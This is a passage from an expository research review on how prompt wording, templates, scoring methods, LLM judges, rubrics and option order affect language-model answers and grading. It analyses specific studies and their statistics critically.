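This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the hidden state and observed the effect, but it supports less than they claim. Replacing one prompt's hidden state with the other's turns the first run partly into the second, and the later the layer where this happens, the fewer layers remain in which the two can differ, so almost any theory would predict the same result. The difference didn't fall to zero, presumably because the replacement affected only the last position in the prompt, and later layers could still draw on the others.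 A stricter test would move the hidden state by the same distance in different directions. If distance is the cause, the direction should matter little.

The other evidence for the theory is that, within each family of models, those with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. But each family contained only two or three models, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly. The models were also small, so the pattern may not hold in larger ones.

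### Interactions between words

A hidden state is hard to relate to the words of a question. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which combinations of words an answer depends on, and whether these change with the template. It measures how masking some of the words changes $v$, the log-odds of the correct answer.

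In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. Their interaction is

$$I_{\{\text{green, hand}\}} = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green only}) - v(\text{hand only}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of "beginner" are −2 with both words masked, −1.8 with only "green" visible, −1.9 with only "hand" visible, and 1 with both visible. Separately, the words add 0.2 and 0.1. Their interaction is $1 + 1.8 + 1.9 - 2 = 2.7$, so nearly all of the effect comes from the combination. For any set of words $S$, the general formula is

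$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{\lvert S \rvert - \lvert S' \rvert} \, v(S'),$$

where $v(S')$ is the log-odds when only the words in $S'$ are visible. The full method also includes a second kind of interaction, in which any one of several words is enough to produce an effect.

Qin and colleagues calculated these interactions under pairs of templates that differed only in small formatting details. One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" changed the model's answer from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. On this analysis, the model still connected laying with eggs but lost the combination that made dogs the right answer.

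An interaction counted as unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or more than halved. When the answer changed, about half of the important interactions changed sign, and fewer than 7% were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most were unstable (60–80% in the examples the paper shows). If the analysis is right, how a model reaches an answer can change considerably even when the answer doesn't.

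To compare 50 open models, they averaged the relative change in each important interaction,

$$\frac{\lvert I_S - \hat{I}_S \rvert}{(\lvert I_S \rvert + \lvert \hat{I}_S \rvert)/2},$$

where $I_S$ and $\hat{I}_S$ are its values under the two templates. An interaction that doubles scores 0.67, and one that changes sign scores 2, the maximum. The averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. Models that scored lower also tended to give the same answer more often under different templates.

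These scores may exaggerate the instability. An interaction between $k$ words combines $2^k$ outputs, many of them for questions with most of the words masked. If a new template shifts each output by an independent random amount, the interaction typically shifts by $2^{k/2}$ times as much, which is twice as much for two words and 16 times as much for eight. Qin and colleagues found that interactions between many words were the least stable, and this arithmetic alone could produce some of that pattern. If a template instead shifts every output equally, the shifts cancel and the interactions do not change. The measure can therefore miss a uniform shift towards one answer, which can still flip a borderline case.

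It is also unclear whether the interactions reflect how the model works. They always add up exactly to the model's output, but the formula guarantees this for any function, so it is not evidence that they do. The researchers' better argument is that the largest 3–5% of interactions reproduce the output quite closely.

Instability was lower in instruction-tuned models, in larger models of the same series, and when the prompt contained solved examples. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Qin and colleagues suggest that a new template may send the question through different parts of such a model. This is plausible, but comparing models cannot prove it because they also differ in other ways. The evidence for solved examples is stronger because the researchers added them to prompts for the same models. In each case, the improvement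 came mainly from interactions between small numbers of words, but the researchers did not alter any interactions inside a model to test whether its answers became more stable.

### Changing one component

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) made a change of this kind in an experiment on MedGemma 4B, a small Google model that answers questions about chest X-rays. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into many separate components, to look for components that changed when a rewording reversed the model's answer.

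One of these responded to how formal the question was. Its value was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart). Among questions containing the word "evidence", it was high for a formal one and low for a casual one, so it wasn't merely detecting that word. When it was high, the model was more likely to answer "no".

The researchers took 158 cases in which a rewording had reversed the answer and undid the rewording's effect on this one component. On average, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" moved 45% of the way back to their original value, and in 23 cases the original answer returned. They then set the component to zero for a larger set of questions. The share of questions whose answer reversed fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Doing the same to random components had no effect.

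This is more specific than Liu and Chu's replacement of a hidden state, because it changes only one component. The 45% may be somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the component for its large changes in the same 158 cases. But setting the component to zero also reduced the share of reversed answers on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, from 42.4% to 33.8%.

The model may not have been wrong to respond to formality. A doctor who asks whether there is "radiographic evidence" of a condition may expect a higher standard of proof than one who asks whether the picture shows it. The component is also only one of several causes of the reversed answers. Setting any one of four others to zero reduced the number of reversals by at least 18%, and most reversals remained even without the component with the largest effect.

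## How sensitivity is measured, and how much of it the measurement produces

Researchers usually measure a model's prompt sensitivity from its answers alone. They give it the same questions under several prompts, score its answers and compare the results. The figure they report depends on the model, but also on how they score the answers and summarise the scores.

### The main measures

In this invented example, one model answers five questions under three wordings of the same instruction.

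| Invented results | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| Wording B | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 60% |
| Wording C | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 60% |

The most common measures use only the last column. If $A_i$ is the accuracy under prompt $i$ and $\bar{A}$ is the average over $n$ prompts, the standard deviation is

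$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - \bar{A})^2},$$

and the spread is the highest $A_i$ minus the lowest. Both are zero in the table, yet three of the five questions changed between right and wrong. The share of items that change is 60%, and the averages hide it because every loss on one question comes with a gain on another.

The spread also depends on how many prompts the researchers try, since more prompts give more chances of an extreme result. If accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected spread is about 5 points over five prompts and 10 over a hundred. This partly explains why a search through hundreds of layouts, such as FormatSpread, reports large gaps.

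The share of changed items also grows with the number of prompts. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measure the share of questions a model gets right under every wording (20% in the table) and the share it gets right under at least one (80%). The gap between these two shares also widens with more prompts. The researchers treat the higher figure as an estimate of what the model knows but cannot always retrieve, though lucky guesses can inflate it. Someone guessing among four options under six wordings would be right at least once on 82% of questions. The questions in the paper are not multiple-choice, so guessing should matter less there.

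Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variation in a model's results into a part that comes from the questions and a part that comes from the prompts. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question and $P$ is the prompt, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

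The first term is large when some questions are consistently easier than others, and the second is large when answers to the same question change with the prompt. In the table, the total of 0.24 splits into 0.107 for the questions and 0.133 for the prompts. On this measure, the prompts account for 56% of the variation, even though accuracy was the same for every prompt.

Researchers who want to compare models often care more about the ranking than the scores. Suppose two prompts each rank $K$ models, and $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $k$. Spearman's rank correlation is

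$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k} d_k^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation between two rankings of the models is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. With many prompts, the average correlation over all pairs of prompts comes close to Kendall's $W$, which Mizrahi and colleagues used. Both measures depend on the choice of models as well as the prompts, because a tiny shift in scores can reverse two models that are half a point apart.

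### Correct answers marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each.

For multiple-choice questions, many researchers, including Sclar and colleagues, take the most probable option as the model's answer instead of having it write one. This can go wrong when the template changes the form of the answer. One template numbers the options from 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:". Another tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts its reply with "I", so the probability of a bare letter at that point may reveal little about which option it would pick.

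Hua and colleagues let the models write their answers instead. They then gave an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and asked it whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had ranged from 25% to 90% under the old method. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

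Rankings became more stable as well. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models in the study.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A correlation of 0.92 is about what would result if the two closest models, Llama-3.1 and Ministral, swapped places under three of the 12 templates and nothing else changed. Their average scores differed by less than a point. The GPQA correlation of 0.50 still indicates considerable reordering. It rises to 0.90 when all seven models are included, but the three added models are proprietary. If they beat the open models under every template, as their ARC-Challenge averages suggest, including them makes any ranking look more stable.

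Two other results support the argument about scoring. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule-based program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both, so stable results evidently depend more on accurate scoring than on using a judge. The judge also cut the standard deviation for Llama-2, an older model, from 14.1 to 1.8 points, so the effect isn't confined to recent models.

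Phi-4's very low score under Mehta's JSON wrapper looks like the same problem, since the program could not read answers inside code blocks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) lists both prompt formatting and answer extraction as sources of variation in a model's result on a given question. An experiment that changes the format but keeps a rigid extraction rule can easily mix up their effects.

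Bad scoring cannot explain every earlier result, though. When reordering the examples led GPT-3 to label nearly every film review negative, it mislabeled the positive ones, and a judge would presumably have marked those answers wrong too.

### The human check

Hua and colleagues also asked three students to mark answers by hand. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Their marks agreed well with the LLM judge's on most benchmarks.

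For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. This share ranged from 52% on GPQA to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Hua and colleagues take this as further evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, but correctness changed at least once for the other 27% of the questions. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, it changed for 7 of 50 questions, even though the model's average had barely moved.

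The 27% overstates the effect of a single rewording, because it includes every question where even one of the 12 results differed. Two templates picked at random would give different results on about 4% of the sampled ARC-Challenge questions, based on the reported agreement and assuming that Gemma-2 got about 90% of them right. On MATH, the solved examples changed along with the template, so some of the changes in results may not be due to wording. Still, the results are good evidence that individual answers are sensitive, even though they come from the most influential argument against prompt sensitivity.

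Romanou and colleagues tested newer models and told them to output the letter of their answer, which leaves less room for formatting problems. They changed the prompts in several ways and, for each kind of change, recorded the drop in performance from the worst version, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Paraphrases | Typos and other word-level changes |
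|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 7.5 |

Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores very little, which fits the argument of Hua and colleagues. GPT-5 was an exception, but the researchers had limited its reasoning, and more reasoning might have helped. Typos lowered every model's score by several points, so the type of change clearly mattered in this study. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found instead that different types of change acted largely as interchangeable noise. Its examples include replacing spaces with tabs, and small formatting changes like that may differ less in their effects than paraphrases and typos do.

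Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to the prompt. This is an upper limit, because they ran each prompt only once and so counted any run-to-run variation as an effect of the prompt.

### The judge has a prompt too

If a judge scores the answers, its own sensitivity affects the measurement. Hua and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge mattered by replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge. The averages and rankings were nearly the same. The main difference was in the results for Gemini's own answers, which had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when Gemini judged them and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini did. They do not report testing reworded instructions for the judge.

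Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did reword them. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks, each under two instructions meant to ask for the same thing. One instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct", for example, and another asks whether it is "accurate". To allow for run-to-run variation, they also repeated the identical prompts. Their main measure is

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}},$$

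where JSS, the Judge Sensitivity Score, is the share of items on which two verdicts agree. $\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ compares the two wordings, and $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ compares a wording with its own repeat. A negative difference means that rewording the prompt changed more verdicts than repeating it did.

| Task | Average loss of agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
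| Say whether a statement is correct | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a loss of less than two points as too small to matter. Models from the same company tend to behave alike. After the researchers accounted for this, only the losses on coherence and factual correctness clearly exceeded two points.

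Much of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the loss shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A judge with five possible ratings has more borderline cases than one with two, and most of the original disagreements were probably between neighbouring ratings. The same is true of marks given to people, which often use even finer scales.

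A judge that often disagrees with itself can look insensitive to wording on this measure. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that a judge gives verdict $k$ to an item under the two wordings. The wordings agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$, and repeats agree with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k^2 + q_k^2)$ on average. The expected difference is therefore

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

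A judge that always gives 4 under one wording and always 3 under the other scores −1, the largest possible loss. If it instead gives 4 with a probability of 60% under one wording and 40% under the other, and 3 otherwise, its more likely verdict still changes, but it scores only −0.04.

One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash lost just 0.2 points of agreement on coherence, but it rated the same summary differently 37% of the time when the prompt was identical. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore leave out results where a judge's repeated ratings matched less than 90% of the time.

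They withdrew the first version of the benchmark after review, partly because one template had reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every judge look less consistent than it was. The rebuilt version avoids this, but no independent researcher has checked that its paired instructions mean the same thing. It also includes no judges from OpenAI.

*JudgeSense* does not show that Hua and colleagues were wrong to use a judge, because their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it, which is usually easy. The judges in *JudgeSense* had to assess a text without an answer key. Some matches are harder to decide even with a key. On NarrativeQA, which asks for short answers about long stories, the judge of Hua and colleagues agreed much less with the students, who also disagreed more with one another.

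In a small experiment in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared pairs of answers to ten questions 20 times under each of two prompts. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, the answer that won most often under one prompt did not do so under the other.

Verdicts on identical prompts also varied considerably between runs. In the main experiment (29 questions at a temperature of 1), an average of 13.6% of them differed from the majority. But a majority over 20 trials is fairly reliable. Yagubyan estimates that it matches the majority over 50 trials about 97% of the time, so chance alone should have changed the winner in only about one of the 20 cases.

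The rate is very uncertain. Even if the 20 cases were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 9% to 49%. Yagubyan also chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. The second prompt added step-by-step instructions, which some readers would count as a change to the task.

In larger evaluations, the choice of judge may matter more than the wording of its prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges assess 141 responses from a safety benchmark under five prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the prompt by itself for less than 0.5%. Particular combinations of prompt and judge accounted for another 12.4%, which suggests that the same rewording affected the judges differently.

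### Averages and single items

A simplified version of Messing's formula shows why averages can be stable when single answers are not. For $N$ questions and $V$ prompts, leaving out judges and repeated runs, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV}.$$

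The last term covers prompts that help on some questions and hurt on others, and it shrinks as the number of questions grows. Suppose a rewording flips 100 of 1,000 answers, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The number of correct answers typically changes by only about 10, or one percentage point.

The middle term covers prompts that raise or lower scores on all questions together, and only adding prompts, not questions, reduces it. This was a minor problem in Messing's test on MMLU, where accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.3% under four prompts, and all the terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance of the average.

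Studies that reword the questions themselves find much the same contrast. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models. Model rankings on the original questions and on the paraphrases correlated above 0.9 on every benchmark. Yet on average, a model answered 15% to 30% of the questions differently depending on the wording, with the share varying by benchmark.

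They also scored answers by probability, but the rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise is less likely to explain the differences here. The instructions and answer format stayed the same across all six wordings of the question, so scoring errors should have affected each wording about equally.

Accuracy fell for most models, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the original questions in training, in which case part of the fall would come from losing the benefit of memorisation. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate.

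Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This is compatible with the stable rankings, because a swap between any two models counts as an altered ranking. With 30 models, a Kendall correlation of 0.9 still allows about 22 of the 435 pairs to change places.

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on questions that require a written answer. They reworded each question several times and kept only paraphrases that passed two automatic checks of meaning. The table compares two measures of change on single questions with the change in accuracy when each question's most common result across all wordings replaces its result for the original wording.

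| Percentage points or % of questions | Change in accuracy | Original result differs from the most common one | Wordings give conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, school mathematics | −0.4 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, short factual questions | +0.1 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, questions about common misconceptions | 0.0 | 23.1 | 39.2 |

The 23.1% includes more than changes between right and wrong answers. On the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues counted "not attempted" as a third result, so a model that answers wrongly under one wording and declines under another counts as inconsistent. The mathematics problems have no third category. On the short factual questions, Qwen3 1.7B got only about 1% right, but its original result differed from the most common one for 21.8%, so nearly all of those differences must be between a wrong answer and no answer.

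Some of the remaining changes may have occurred because the paraphrase altered the question. Human readers judged that 2% to 8% of the paraphrases they checked, depending on the dataset, did not ask exactly the same thing. Run-to-run variation may account for a few more. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

It is also hard to predict which wording will fail. Razavi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a given wording correctly. On one set of trivia questions, the classifier was right about 66% of the time, while always predicting failure would have been right a little over half the time. Asking the models themselves was no better, and Llama 3.1 predicted success for almost every question.

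The most encouraging result for recent models comes from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B judged ten moral scenarios, each written in two equivalent versions. Madur ran every model with its reasoning mode on and off (or at its lowest setting, for Gemini) and took the majority of three answers as the verdict. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine of the ten scenarios.

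Madur concludes that the models are not brittle, but ten pairs are too few to establish this. A model that changed its verdict on one pair in four would still show no change across ten pairs about 6% of the time, and a consistency of 0.90 means that one verdict in ten did change. The scenarios may also have been easy to judge consistently. All five models agreed on 79 of the study's 100 scenarios, many of which are variations on famous examples such as the trolley problem, so few of the verdicts were probably close.

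Hua and colleagues are largely right about benchmark averages. If the scoring accepts a correct answer in any form, rewording the instruction usually changes a recent model's accuracy by no more than a few points and mostly reorders models whose scores were already close. This does not extend to typing errors, or to the unusual separators that lowered GPT-4o's performance so much in the experiments by Su and colleagues.

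Every one of these studies found some individual items whose results changed when the prompt did. The number depends on the model, how many wordings are tested and how close the decisions are, and nobody has a precise figure for the strongest current models. GPT-5.5's low instability with nonsense text suggests that the number may be small for questions with a definite answer. Coherence ratings changed far more often than answers to factual questions, and assessing an essay is much closer to rating coherence.

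## How the wording of grading instructions changes marks

The judges in the studies above mostly scored text written by other models, using short instructions. A prompt for marking an exam is longer and has more parts to change. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, used prompts of about 22,000 characters for a practical university exam in computer vision. Each prompt gave the model a role, the exam question, a rubric (the written criteria and score levels), general guidelines, the points available for each item, a model solution and one student's work. The model had to return a score and its reasons.

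If a change to the prompt sets a different standard, a different mark is not an error. The right-hand column of this table is a rough guide, though some cases are debatable.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Does changing it set a different standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." | Yes, if it changes how generously to award credit |
| Rubric | Criteria, with a description of each level | Usually, if the content changes |
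| Order of levels or criteria | From 1 up to 5, or from 5 down to 1 | No |
| Score scale | 1 to 5, or E to A | Not if each level keeps its description |
| Output format | A score in plain text or in JSON | No |
| Document | The student's answer | No, this is the work to be marked |

### The role

The computer vision exam had 570 students and was worth 35 points. Two people marked each student's work independently, and Habibullah and colleagues used the average of the two marks as the reference. They then tested 171 configurations, each a combination of a model, a prompt and settings. The best one, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral role, differed from the reference by 1.64 points on average, while the two human graders differed from each other by 2.61.

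These two figures are not quite comparable, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors. If the graders' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a third person as reliable as the first two would differ from their average by about 2.3 points. Gemini's error was also smaller than that.

The table quotes the neutral role. The researchers also tried a three-sentence "strict" preamble. It began "You are a HARSH teaching assistant" and told the model to award "the MINIMUM defensible score" for work that was incomplete or buggy or that departed from the rubric. It ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." A milder "rigorous" preamble asked the model to apply the rubric precisely, but did not tell it to award the minimum score or refuse partial credit.

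| Average error (points out of 35) | Neutral | Rigorous | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 6.15 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.52 | 4.69 | 13.52 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 | 2.74 | 9.66 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 | 3.06 | 3.78 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 3.92 | 5.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | not tested | 4.43 |

Under the strict preamble, 14 of the 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had an average error of 8 points or more. The 8-point cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and one of the other three models had an average error of 7.92, but eight models were off by more than 13 points. The average human mark was about 26, so an error of 26 means that the model gave almost everyone zero. A model's size was a poor predictor of its error.

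The closed models, which companies offer only as a service, continued to grade, but their marks still changed considerably. Gemini Flash-Lite's marks were on average 5.4 points too low under the strict preamble and 4.0 points too high under a "lenient" one, so the same students would have received over nine more points out of 35 under the lenient preamble. An instructor who asks for leniency may want higher marks, but probably wouldn't expect one short preamble to change them by a quarter of the exam's total.

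The word "HARSH" caused little of the error. When the researchers changed only that adjective and kept the two instructions about credit, errors moved by about one to two points. Mistral-Small-24B still gave almost everyone zero when the preamble called it a "FAIR" teaching assistant. With the harsh opening alone, its error was 5.62. Adding the sentence about the minimum score raised this to 10.33, and adding the sentence about partial credit instead raised it to 26.04. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the sentence about the minimum score increased the error more than the one about partial credit.

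A human assistant given these instructions would presumably mark lower too. No human graders marked the exam under the strict preamble, so how far the marks should have fallen is unknown. But the models could not reliably follow the instruction about partial credit, because the researchers had removed the output of the students' programs and nobody ran the code during grading. A model had to guess from reading the code whether a task ran correctly. The instruction also conflicted with the rubric, which awarded partial credit.

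Some of the resulting marks contradict the written reasons given for them. On the first question, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave one student 0 out of 12, although its reasons listed items worth 10 points. Both human graders gave that student 12. The researchers checked two runs by hand and found that the written reasons included partial credit for 20% and 43% of the answers marked zero.

Removing the list of points for each item made the error worse in all five models tested. If the conflict between the instructions explained such cases, the removal should have reduced the error, because it left less text in favour of partial credit. Habibullah and colleagues suggest that the list may instead have kept the scores from falling to zero, but they have not tested this.

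They repeated the experiment on a machine learning exam with 1,038 students. The strict preamble made ten of the open-weight models grade worse and seven grade better. Most of the models had marked this exam too generously under the neutral role, so harsher marking cancelled some of their error. An instructor who tried the preamble only on this exam, with one of those seven models, might have concluded that it improved grading.

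Fine-tuning, or further training on solved examples, largely removed the problem. The researchers trained five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,900 human-graded examples from the two exams. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On work by computer vision students who were not in the training data, the models' average errors ranged from 1.75 to 2.01 points. Before training, the strict preamble had raised one model's error from 4.06 to 23.81 points. After training, neither that preamble nor two other harsh ones changed any model's error by more than 0.32 points on either exam.

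This stability is a drawback for an instructor who wants stricter marking. The trained models have learned the standard of the people who graded the examples, and the preamble seems to have little effect on their marks. A stricter preamble would probably produce almost the same marks, and the instructor would need new graded examples to change them.

### How much rubric to include

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) used about 40,000 student essays from three collections to test the effect of giving a model the full rubric that human graders use. In the short prompt, they told the model it was an expert essay grader and gave it the score scale, plus the names of the traits to score, such as "Cohesion" or "Grammar", when there were several. The long prompt also included the full description of every score level.

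They measured agreement with human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, a standard measure in essay scoring. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of essays to which the model gives level $i$ and the human raters level $j$, and let $E_{ij}$ be the share one would expect if the two sets of marks were unrelated. Then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Perfect agreement scores 1, and a model that gives every essay the same mark scores 0. Because the measure squares the size of each disagreement, a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The table shows the results for two of the five open-weight models.

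| Agreement with human marks | Model | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall mark (ASAP 2.0) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 | 0.592 |
| Six traits (ELLIPSE) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.321 | 0.235 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.201 | 0.214 |
| Three traits (DREsS) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.371 | 0.342 |

The full rubric helped all five models when they gave a single overall mark. When they scored several traits, the rubric lowered agreement in seven of ten comparisons, raised it in two and made no difference in one.

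Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. This is plausible, but the collections also differ in their students, scales and rubrics, so the number of traits may not be the reason. Llama 3.1 70B also marked cohesion more severely under the full rubric. On a five-point scale, its marks were 0.55 points below the human marks, compared with 0.12 below under the short prompt.

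The short prompt leaves the model to decide what "Excellent" means, so the two prompts arguably set different standards. That would explain why the marks differed, but not why agreement with the human raters fell under the full rubric. The raters had presumably worked from that rubric, so it should have brought the model's standard closer to theirs.

Part of the improvement on the overall mark may come from the model giving fewer fractional marks. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B matched the human mark exactly on 17.4% of the essays, yet its average error was 0.73. The model must have given some fractional marks, although the prompt required whole numbers, because otherwise each of the other 82.6% would have been off by at least one point and the average error would have been at least 0.83. With the full rubric, exact matches rose to 47.1%, and some of that rise could be due to more whole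 numbers.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring one criterion at a time is better. Half of the study used student essays and half used model-written text. The study measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares how the model and the human raters rank pairs of essays. It is 1 if they agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. It ignores severity, so taking a point off every score the model gave would not change it.

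On the student essays, Llama 3.1 70B agreed significantly better with human raters on 11 of 13 criteria when each criterion had its own prompt. With the same change, GPT-4o did better on six criteria and worse on four. Adding three scored examples and some background to the separate prompts raised GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 criteria but lowered Llama's on seven. The same edit to a rubric can therefore improve one model's grading and worsen another's, even when the aim is only to rank the essays correctly.

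Huynh and colleagues also compared marks under two kinds of rubric, one for overall quality and one for separate criteria. Raters using the overall rubrics are instructed to consider awareness of the audience and ignore conventions such as spelling. The separate criteria leave out audience awareness but include one for conventions. An essay with good ideas and poor spelling should therefore do better under the overall rubric, so a difference between the two marks is not a model error.

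Removing other reference material can affect marks more than the rubric's length does. For the computer vision exam, removing the general guidelines or the list of points changed Gemini Flash-Lite's average error by at most 0.12 points. Removing the model solution moved its marks from 1.8 points too low on average to 3.3 too high, a gain of about five points out of 35 for the average student. The average error rose by only 0.8 points, so someone who looked only at the error would have missed most of this change.

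### Choosing a level from a list

A detailed rubric often lists the scores from 1 to 5, each with a description. To give a mark, the model has to choose the description that best fits the work and output its label, as it would when answering a multiple-choice question. In both cases, the model computes a probability for each permitted label, and that probability can depend on the label itself and its place in the list as well as on the description.

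Position bias is a model's tendency to favor options in a particular place in a list. It is easy to miss in grading because rubrics normally list the levels in the same order. If the list runs from 1 to 5, the marks from a model that favors the last option simply look generous.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated the two by putting the levels in ten different orders. The first five start with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and rotate it (2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and so on), and the other five do the same with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Each level appears exactly twice in each place. If a model gives score $s$ with probability $p_s$ whatever the order, the share of its choices that fall in any one place is

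$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s=1}^{5} 2\,p_s = \frac{1}{5}.$$

This holds even if the model gives nearly everything a 4, so any clear departure from 20% must come from position.

On the 96 human-written stories that make up one of the four datasets, Gemma-3-27B chose the level listed last 29.3% of the time and the level listed first 13.9% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first level 26.4% of the time and the last 18.9%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. All six judges received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the model.

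The researchers also estimated how much each position adds to an option's score, in log-odds. For Gemma-3-27B, these amounts had a standard deviation of 0.72. If two levels fit a story equally well and one gains 0.72 from its position, its probability rises from 50% to 67%. As with rewording, this should mostly change close decisions, so it should most affect work on the border between two levels, which is often also a grade boundary.

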